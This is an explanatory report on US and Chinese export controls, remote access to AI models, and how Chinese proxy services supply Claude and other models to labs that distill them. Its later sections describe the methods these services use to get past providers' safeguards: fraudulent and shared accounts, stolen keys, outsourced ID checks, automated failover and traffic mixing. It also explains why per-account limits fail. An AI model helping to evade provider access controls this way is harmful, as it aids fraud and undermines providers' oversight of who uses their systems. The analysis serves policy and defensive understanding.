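# Illicit API access and model distillation as a way around chip export controls

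## What chip controls, model APIs and distillation are

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that developers use to train and run advanced AI models. A company in China that cannot buy those chips may still be able to send questions over the internet to a model that runs on them in another country. If it keeps the answers, it can train its own model on them, a method called distillation. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest US AI developers, accused Chinese companies of doing this, as did a joint report by the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, according to Caixin Global. Most of the public evidence comes from these accusers, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse.

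### Why the chips matter

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with input text. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the model predicts text well. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H200 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, one H200 would take about 475 years to train the model, while 10,000 working in parallel would take about two and a half weeks.

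Running the finished model takes less computation per token than training it, about two operations per parameter. But that computation repeats for every token the model handles, so a popular model needs many chips long after its training ends. The chip also has to keep fetching the parameters from memory, so one with fast arithmetic and slow memory will spend much of its time waiting for data.

The first US controls restricted the advanced chips that developers use to train and operate AI models, along with the equipment for making such chips, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS judged that the controls had made limited progress toward their goals and had pushed Beijing harder toward making its own chips.

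### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

Export controls work through licenses. The government lists goods by technical performance, and an exporter who wants to send a listed item to a listed destination must apply for a license. Officials have reviewed applications to send the strongest AI chips to China with a "presumption of denial", which in practice means they usually refuse.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, placed new controls on advanced computing chips on October 7, 2022 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). These controls cut Chinese buyers off from Nvidia's best products of the time, the A100 and the H100. Nvidia built slower versions for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 BIS changed the thresholds to cover those too. Under the later rule, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*,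 exporters have needed a license since November 2023 to send these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the delivery address is elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated this requirement in guidance dated May 31.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that also covered the parameters of some models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally withdraw most of it, including the category for model parameters, until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In 2025 the Trump administration also stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had cut down to fit the 2023 limits, and allowed them again within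 months.

The larger loosening of chip controls began on December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200. The H200 was Nvidia's second-best AI chip, and permission came in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The chips were to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, Technopolis News reported in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

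BIS turned the announcement into regulation the next month. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider a license application case by case if the chip's "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. By the manufacturers' published specifications, the H200 comes to about 15,800 and AMD's MI325X to just under 20,950, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are far above the limit.

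The exporter must also certify a good deal else:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- An independent US laboratory will test the chips before they leave.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips over a network.

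Anything outside these terms, including a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, still meets the presumption of denial.

Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), a House Foreign Affairs Committee press release that accompanied normally confidential licensing records for December 2025 through May 2026. The records list 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). The first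 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under China's own case-by-case import licenses, according to James in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

Sales then picked up. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-center products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. She said on the same call that the company was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason, as Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

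As of early December 2026, a seller can still apply to export an H200 or an MI325X to a buyer in China, but Nvidia is not shipping any. The United States still bars sales of its most advanced chips to China (Associated Press, via ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Congress was close to adding a ban on Blackwell sales, for at least 18 months, to the annual defense bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Since November 19, exporters have needed a license for chips bound for any data center in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

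### What an API is, and who may use one

That last rule deals with customers who rent chips, load their own software onto them and train or run whatever model they like. Most users of advanced AI instead use a model that its developer or a cloud company is already running.

Software reaches such a model through an API, short for application programming interface. The customer opens an account, which links a name, contact details and a means of payment to a set of usage limits. The provider then issues a key, a long secret string that the customer's software attaches to each request. The key identifies the account to charge, and anyone who holds it can use it, including a friend, a reseller or a thief. Each request contains a prompt. The provider's chips do all the computing, and the provider's system sends back text. A request and its response together are called an exchange, and companies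 measure suspected extraction by the number of exchanges. The provider charges for the tokens sent and received, usually at a price per million.

When someone in Shanghai sends a question to a model hosted in Virginia, the model runs on chips in Virginia. No hardware crosses a border, and the customer never receives the model's parameters. The provider can still refuse the customer's next request, whereas a chip exporter loses that control once the chips have shipped. But the provider can use this control only if it knows who is asking, and it sees only an account, a payment method, a network address and the prompts.

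Large US providers refuse Chinese customers, mainly as a matter of company policy. OpenAI told developers in June 2024 that it would block API traffic from China and other unsupported places starting July 9. Google has left mainland China off the list of places where developers may use the API for its Gemini models. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extended its location-based exclusion to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported countries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives national security as the reason for withholding commercial access from China and from Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

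In 2026 the Trump administration also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. The restriction ended on July 1. Officials can therefore use export powers to control access to a hosted model, though the company's terms have mostly governed ordinary API traffic.

### Distillation and the route around the controls

Distillation is the training of a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Companies commonly use it to save money. A company with a large, expensive model might have it answer a million customer-service questions, train a much smaller model to reproduce the answers, and sell the smaller one at a fraction of the price. The smaller model will usually be worse at most things but good enough at that task. Anthropic calls the method widely used and legitimate, and says that leading labs routinely shrink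 their own models this way. According to Caixin Global, Meta openly described using distillation throughout the training of its Muse Glimmer model, which it released in August 2026.

Because the student can learn from text alone, a developer can train it without the teacher's parameters or its owner's knowledge. This makes an API useful to a developer who is short of chips. Suppose a lab in Shenzhen wants a strong coding model but cannot buy Blackwell chips. An American company runs such a model on its own large supply of Blackwells, but will not accept the lab as a customer. The lab instead uses a proxy service, a reseller that passes requests through accounts it controls, which US agencies also call a "transfer station". The proxy uses fraudulent accounts, opened under false identities or paid for with stolen cards, and replaces them as the provider shuts them down. The lab sends a large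 number of programming problems through these accounts and saves the solutions, along with the model's step-by-step working where it can get it. It then trains its own model on what it has saved.

The final step, training the student model on the teacher's answers, still takes chips. The lab could use licensed H200s, older stock, chips from Chinese manufacturers or a rented data center. It hopes to save part of the computing and research that went into the teacher, but how much it saves is disputed. Anthropic argues that large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips, so distillation strengthens the case for controlling them. That argument suits a company that has long supported the controls, but it is still true that a lab needs chips to make use of the answers it collects.

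### Three senses of "illicit"

Anthropic calls the covert, large-scale version of this "illicit distillation". The word "illicit" lumps together breach of contract, fraud and violation of export law, though conduct can be one of these without being the others.

The mildest violation is breach of contract. Providers' terms commonly forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs, and may exclude whole countries. If a developer in California signs up under her own name, pays with her own card and trains a rival model on the outputs, she has broken her agreement, and the provider can close her account or sue. Her conduct can fairly be called "unauthorized distillation", but she hasn't misrepresented her identity or exported anything.

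Fraud is deception about who is making a request or who is paying for it. Someone who runs up charges on a stolen API key to do his homework commits fraud without distilling anything. He may not even be breaching the provider's terms, since he never agreed to them.

The 2018 statute behind the chip rules authorizes the government to regulate the export and reexport of items under US jurisdiction, and their transfer within a foreign country, according to BIS. A trader who ships Blackwell servers to Shenzhen without a license violates those rules even if the buyer pays in full, uses its real name and never sends a prompt to an American model. A lab that buys a model's answers through a proxy has probably helped to break the provider's terms, and its supplier may well have committed fraud, but nobody has shipped a chip. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill to extend the controls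 to remote access, told Congress that the existing "physical export controls" do not apply to it, ABC News reported.

When Anthropic accused three Chinese labs in February 2026, it alleged that they had used fraudulent accounts and violated its terms and regional restrictions. It said only that distillation undermines export controls, not that the labs had committed an export-control offense. The legal status of distillation itself is unsettled in both the US and China. A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin Global that American companies have lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law defines the practice clearly enough to act on.

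## Why export controls on chips do not cover remote use

The loophole that Lawler complained about comes from the wording of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the chip rules. The law firm Freshfields explained in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) that the act covers the "export, re-export, and in-country transfer" of items, which can be goods, software or technology. In each case, an item moves or changes hands. When a data center in Malaysia rents out its chips by the hour, the chips stay in their racks, and a customer in Beijing receives only the results of calculations.

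BIS adopted this reading in January 2009, when it issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a grid or cloud is not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed the position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It took a similar position on software. If a company hosted a program on an American server and let foreigners use it there, no export occurred, provided that they could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology. A model offered through an API fits that description quite well.

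In November 2026 BIS regulated chips on their way to the data center, which closed much of the gap for companies that rent chips in bulk. It kept most of its earlier position on remote use.

### The narrower rules that already applied

A foreign customer could still break export law remotely. Freshfields noted that remote access to controlled technology can count as an export. If an engineer in Shenzhen opens a restricted chip design on a server in Texas, she has the design, so the server's location hardly matters.

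Other rules depend on what the customer is doing. American citizens and companies may need a license from BIS, or from the Treasury's sanctions office, to support certain activities abroad, even if they ship nothing. In May 2025 BIS warned that these rules could apply to an American who helps train an AI model for a Chinese party while knowing that the model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud company that rents chips to a Chinese online retailer would have no such knowledge, so it would usually have had no reason to apply for a license.

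BIS can also attach conditions to hardware export licenses, such as the customer screening it requires of H200 buyers. These conditions apply only to exports that require a license, and until recently exporters could send the same chips to much of Southeast Asia without one.

### Renting chips in Indonesia and Malaysia

The Wall Street Journal traced one such arrangement in November 2025. Aivres, a server maker in California, sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of about 2,300. Indosat installed them in a Jakarta data center for a customer it had already found, a Shanghai AI company called INF Tech.

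INF Tech could not have bought those chips. But Aivres sold them to an Indonesian company, exports to Indonesia did not then require a license, and INF Tech never owned the chips or took delivery of them. Each step was apparently lawful, unless INF Tech used the chips for military or weapons work.

The same newspaper had reported a cruder case that June. Four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 4.8 petabytes of training data on hard drives, 15 in each man's luggage. Their company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. Uploading that much data might have been slow and conspicuous. The trained model would be easier to bring back because it is a much smaller file.

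Nobody has a reliable count of all the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, cites reports that suggest a minimum of 670,000 "H100-equivalents", meaning the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips. IAPS calculated that even this amount would raise China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent, which implies that China would have roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents without it. The estimate is for 2026, before the November rule could have had much effect.

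### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

According to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, and BIS issued it. The rule requires a license to move chips within a foreign country as well as for new shipments, and it treats companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo the same as Chinese ones. The requirement applies only if whoever moves the chips knows that the data center will provide those companies with "significant" computing power.

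"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS also uses for single chips, according to Morrison Foerster. An H200 scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the limit. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack scores about 40,000 based on Nvidia's published speeds, so it takes 300. The Jakarta cluster would be at nearly eight times the limit.

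BIS adds together "linked" data centers, which share work and data as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by spreading a customer across several buildings. BIS also requires a license when an operator changes what it does with chips it already has, for instance by giving a hall of servers to a Chinese customer a year after they arrived. Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face possible restrictions on future exports.

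BIS exempted recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, which it said do not pose the same threat (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). It also began requiring licenses for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies with operations there can avoid this requirement by reporting their shipments. A repeat of the Jakarta sale would therefore need a license on two separate grounds, the country and the customer.

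According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule came out, and suggested that Chinese labs may now train models at home and run them overseas. Morrison Foerster advised data-center companies to consider objecting to the limit and to the way BIS adds up linked sites. It also called some of the agency's claims about the legality of past rentals "contestable". Operators could face penalties if BIS treats deals that companies believed were lawful as violations.

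All of this still depends on a chip being moved. By the rule's logic, a data center in Virginia whose chips have never left the United States exports nothing, so it does not appear to need a license to serve a Chinese tenant. Wiley concluded that the rule materially narrows the old exemption for remote use but does not fully overturn it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a more direct fix, the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 statute covers, alongside export, reexport and transfer. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate. A House committee approved the current bill, H.R. 2683, by 51 votes to 0, and the full House passed it by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. In the floor debate, Representative Bill Huizenga argued that those who can't buy the chips shouldn't be able to rent them either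 (Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

The House text defines remote access as a foreign person using a network connection to reach an item under US jurisdiction from a different location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The access can be deliberate, reckless or negligent, but the bill does not lower the standard of intent for a criminal conviction.

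The bill would give BIS the power to require licenses for remote access, but would not itself prohibit any particular rental. The penalties in the 2018 act would apply to people who provide unlawful access as well as those who use it. BIS would then have to specify in regulations which items, customers and uses were covered. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about those regulations, but would not need their approval.

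The House bill applies to "a foreign person" and lists no countries, but the House debate made it sound narrower. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told members that it dealt with foreign persons "of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. His description fits the Senate version, S. 3519, much better. That version covers the governments of those four countries, along with companies and people under their jurisdiction, and it includes Hong Kong and Macau.

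The Senate version also covers fewer services. It applies only to "infrastructure as a service", one of the categories the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses to divide cloud services by how much the customer controls. In this category, the customer rents the basic computing and installs almost everything else. The Senate version does not cover "platform as a service", where the provider manages the machines and system software and the customer brings its own program or data. It also does not cover "software as a service", where the customer uses the provider's finished program, as most people do with email.

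IAPS argued that the Senate's definition is too narrow. A Chinese lab that rented bare servers to train a model would need a license if BIS required one, but if it uploaded the same data to a managed training platform, perhaps on the same chips, it would fall outside the law. IAPS proposed adding platforms to the definition, including any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. This seems right for training, since a lab could otherwise avoid the rule by buying a more convenient product.

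Freshfields, which advises companies on export law, warned that the House bill could bring data centers and their customers "a significant new dimension" of risk because it lets BIS choose which countries and items it covers. IAPS also acknowledged that a very broad law could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software. For example, an American company that sells online accounting software to a factory in Vietnam is giving a foreign person access to software over the internet.

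At the end of July the Remote Access Security Act was still waiting for a Senate vote, and Freshfields suggested that it might pass as part of the annual defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers moved in July to add three other chip measures to that bill. The same three, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, were in the House's version in December, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarized a Bloomberg report. That report said Congress was on track to pass them within days, but did not list the Remote Access Security Act among them.

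### Whether such a law would reach a customer who only sends prompts

A lab that wants to distill an American model does not need to rent a server. It sends prompts and receives text, while the provider decides which chips to use and what runs on them. Under NIST's definitions, this is closest to software as a service, so the Senate's version would not cover it.

The House version might cover API access. IAPS read its definition as apparently broad enough to include software services, which could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. One reading is that the customer has remote access to the chip because her prompt makes it do work, though she has very little control over it. The other, more natural reading treats the model itself as the item being accessed, but BIS would then have to decide which models to control and how to define them.

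IAPS's own proposed amendment raises a similar difficulty. Its wording would cover customers who fine-tune a hosted model through an API, as some providers allow. It is less clear whether a customer who only asks the model questions also "operates" it. IAPS discussed model access as a software service, so it probably did not intend the wording to cover such customers.

The November rule does little to stop a lab from collecting training material through remote access, even when the provider runs its model in an overseas data center. Suppose a lab collects 10 million exchanges in a month, at 2,000 tokens each, from a model with 100 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes about 4 × 10²¹ operations. If an H200 runs at a tenth of its peak speed, 15 or 16 of them could finish the work in a month. The license requirement starts at about 760. The numbers in this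 example are invented, and a larger model would need more chips, but a lab could collect a great deal of training material without coming near the limit.

A broader law would also depend on providers knowing who their customers are. BIS could require a license for every Chinese company that uses an American model, but a Chinese lab that signed up with a false name and a US address would still get access. The law would give providers and proxy services more to fear than a breach of contract, particularly if regulators could punish negligence.

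### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The government has already tried to control hosted models with export law, although its reasons had little to do with distillation. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week. It had limited Mythos, the stronger model, to a small group for fear it would be used in cyberattacks, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

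The order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. API accounts do not normally include proof of the user's nationality. Anthropic said that it could ensure compliance only by switching off both models for every customer (Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Commerce gave two legal grounds. The first was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS tell a particular company it needs a license for certain exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter, and BIS can send one quickly because it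 doesn't have to publish a rule first.

Neither ground changes what counts as an export. Commerce's letter described the controlled act as the "sending or taking of the model out of the United States" by any means, and IAPS found it unclear whether that includes using the model remotely without moving its parameters. Anthropic evidently assumed that it does, or preferred not to test the question.

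The part about foreigners inside the country relies on a doctrine called "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. But someone who chats with Fable sees only its answers and learns nothing about its parameters or code. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considered whether Commerce could have argued that the answers were the controlled item, since the model releases them to the user. But the letter named the models and did not identify any controlled outputs. According to the essay, BIS itself has also said that potential access is not a release.

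According to the same essay, Commerce could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items by giving them a technical definition. The Biden administration had done this in the AI Diffusion Rule (formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*), which created a category for the unpublished parameters of certain advanced models, with a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Even if BIS had enforced the rule, the category would have applied to the parameters, which API customers do not receive.

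The administration's public explanation focused more on Anthropic's conduct. A senior official said the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law, and that the order did not meet that standard.

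About two weeks later, Commerce lifted the license requirement for a list of organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*). On June 30, after a review of the security concerns, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, ending controls that had lasted 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). In July, Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

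The episode showed that Commerce can get a hosted model taken offline in an evening, at least when the company cooperates. It settled much less about the law, because Commerce ended the controls by letter and so never had to defend in court the idea that answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

### China's draft controls

China's commerce ministry has addressed remote use more explicitly. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and APIs, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies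 in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Under the draft controls, a company in Hangzhou would need a license to install a restricted model on servers in Singapore, but it could keep the model in Hangzhou and sell Singaporean customers access without one. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and an exemption for APIs would let Chinese companies keep selling access to their models abroad. Because of that exemption, the controls also would not stop an American lab from collecting a Chinese model's answers and training on them.

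## How proxy services and fraudulent accounts supply access

American export law mostly does not restrict customers who only send prompts, so the main obstacle for a developer in China is the provider's refusal to open an account. Proxy services sell access despite this refusal. Qian (2026) wrote in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that the operator usually runs a server in a country where the provider does business and forwards customers' requests from there. The provider might see a customer in Singapore, while the actual customer pays in yuan through an ordinary Chinese payment app.

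Chinese developers call these services 中转站, or "transfer stations." The services closely resemble the American companies that sell access to many models through a single interface, but those companies have agreements with the providers. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and Qian evidently suspected that much of it was Chinese traffic passing through Singapore.

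### Who buys access

Many buyers just want help writing code. Academics and engineers at several Chinese tech companies told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for this (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*). They can usually reach ChatGPT with a virtual private network, a foreign phone number and a foreign means of payment. Anthropic bans suspected Chinese accounts more aggressively, which has pushed Claude's users toward proxy services. Osawa reported in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that big Chinese tech firms and start-ups were also getting around the restrictions. Qian also lists students, hobbyists, companies that build the model into their own products, and small resellers who buy wholesale as customers.

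Nobody has measured the whole market. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district told The Information for *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models. *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (IANS, 2026) gives a figure of tens of thousands of such businesses nationwide, but IANS took it from a South Korean newspaper's summary of reporting that included The Information's. One heavily subsidized service that opened on May 1, 2026 claimed 1.7 million registered users within a week, according to Wallstreetcn's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, a Chinese tech press article on the resale business.

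Criminals also use this kind of access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who get anonymous access to premium models through intermediaries and automated sign-ups, and abuse free trials to keep their costs down. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that a Chinese app studio bought access to Claude through resellers and used it to run thousands of fake dating profiles.

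AI labs that want training material often buy access from the same networks. Anthropic said that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek, another Chinese AI developer, and from the phone maker Xiaomi. But proxy use is weak evidence of distillation, because a student in China has as much reason to hide her location as a lab does. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a Washington think tank report that treats distillation as a serious threat, cautions that a proxy's presence does not prove that every customer is distilling.

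### Where the accounts come from

Anthropic said that proxy operators open thousands of accounts with false names and stolen cards, and also use API keys stolen from companies and people. According to IANS, some resellers register with email addresses they bought in bulk for earlier cryptocurrency ventures.

This work has split into separate trades. Qian described merchants who only register accounts, others who supply foreign phone numbers for the sign-up checks, and others who handle foreign payments. Most of them handle one or two steps and never deal directly with the rest of the chain. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. Agents now recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to complete these checks in person, Qian wrote, citing informal conversations and desk research.

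Operators also misuse real accounts. Providers give free credit to new customers and discounts to students and start-ups, and an operator who collects enough of these offers can resell the combined access. In February 2026 Anthropic said that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its education accounts, security-research programs and start-up programs. According to Wallstreetcn, some employees of large tech companies quietly connect their employer's cheap or unlimited access to their own proxy and sell it.

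Shared subscriptions are another source of access. A premium subscription costs a flat monthly fee, and a heavy user can get far more out of it than the same money would buy through the API. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, says that Chinese AI companies buy these subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. Resellers share them among paying customers. In Wallstreetcn's example, an operator splits each of 100 subscriptions among 20 customers who each pay $50 a month, which brings in $100,000 a month. If each subscription costs $200 a month, the operator keeps $80,000.

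IANS reported that resellers at the top of the market sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud business through shell companies they set up in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States.

Some of these methods only breach the provider's terms, while others are fraud. Qian could not establish how much of the supply depends on stolen cards, and Anthropic does not break down its published totals for "fraudulent accounts" by method.

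### How a pool of accounts survives a ban

Anthropic calls the networks behind these services "hydra clusters". The largest one it described in February managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network spread requests across Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude, so each company saw only part of the traffic. It also mixed a lab's requests with those of unrelated customers. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, some requests pass through aggregators, which automatically obscure details about the user.

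A single account can serve many unrelated users. Anthropic investigated an account that had been used to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them had spent about an hour on the grant application. Anyone judging the account's purpose from its history would have mistaken these customers for one very active user with unusual interests.

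When a provider bans an account, the operator's software sends the next request through another. The US agencies call this "automated failover" and say it also works between pathways, so a block on the API may only push the traffic onto a cloud platform. Anthropic says that after it banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba's operators, they quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. If a ban shuts down a whole proxy service, Qian wrote, its suppliers can help set up a replacement within hours.

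Small operators are less resilient. Wallstreetcn reported that a wave of bans on accounts with one provider can put services that sell only that provider's models out of business. Some of those operators disappear with their customers' deposits. But a lab with several large suppliers may lose little access.

### What the account numbers mean for usage limits

A provider might try to stop extraction by limiting each account's usage, and Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how well that would work. The company said Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges through more than 3,500 accounts on its busiest day. That averages about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

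The Moonshot case looks very different. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six a day per account.

The other operations for which Anthropic has given both numbers fall in between. The figures for Alibaba's spring campaign come from a June disclosure that SCSP summarized.

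| Operation | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

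If a provider had limited each account to 500 exchanges a day, Alibaba's operators would have needed 6,000 accounts on their busiest day instead of about 3,500, which would probably have been a minor nuisance. A limit of 100 would have required 30,000 accounts, not many more than the almost 25,000 they had reportedly used that spring, though perhaps not all at the same time. That limit would also annoy many paying programmers, because a coding agent can send a new request for every step it takes.

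A daily limit on each account would do little to stop traffic like Moonshot's. It would have to be below six questions to affect the average account, and an office worker who wants help with a spreadsheet can ask that many in a morning.

These averages are crude because an account banned after one day counts the same as one that lasted all ten. If Moonshot's accounts each lasted one day, only about 540 were active at a time, and each handled about 56 requests a day, which is still ordinary use. The counts also cover only the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to each company, so an account that served other customers handled more requests than the table shows. Zhipu's 770,609 exchanges passed through one part of its system, and Anthropic attributed more than 3 million to the company over the same ten days. If the same 273 accounts handled them all, each averaged about 1,100 a day.

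The number of accounts an operator needs is its total traffic divided by the limit per account, so a limit mainly raises the operator's costs. Halving the limit adds little if accounts are nearly free, but it could hurt if each one requires a different person's face and passport. To catch traffic spread as thinly as Moonshot's, a provider has to identify which accounts belong together.

### Prices in the Chinese resale market

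In May 2026, Qian put the usual price at 1 yuan for tokens that the provider sells for $1, a discount of roughly 86 percent at about seven yuan to the dollar. Wallstreetcn found one seller charging 0.18 yuan for the same tokens, under 3 percent of the official price. That seller charged 36 yuan for 100 million tokens, while suppliers at that level of the market were asking 10 yuan for the same number.

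Such margins seem to be getting rarer. An AI consultant told Wallstreetcn that most people who made a fortune had done so several months earlier, and that some of their income came from teaching others to enter the business. Sellers who bought through regular channels could now expect a margin of about 30 percent. The business also carries some legal risk in China, where offering unregistered AI services is illegal. Shanghai police detained the operator of one proxy service in May and released him on bail after 37 days.

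Free credits and shared subscriptions can explain a good part of the discount. Chinese developers explain the rest with the saying "one fish, three meals". The seller profits first from cheap accounts, then from substituting a weaker model or padding the bill, and finally from the customer's data.

### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

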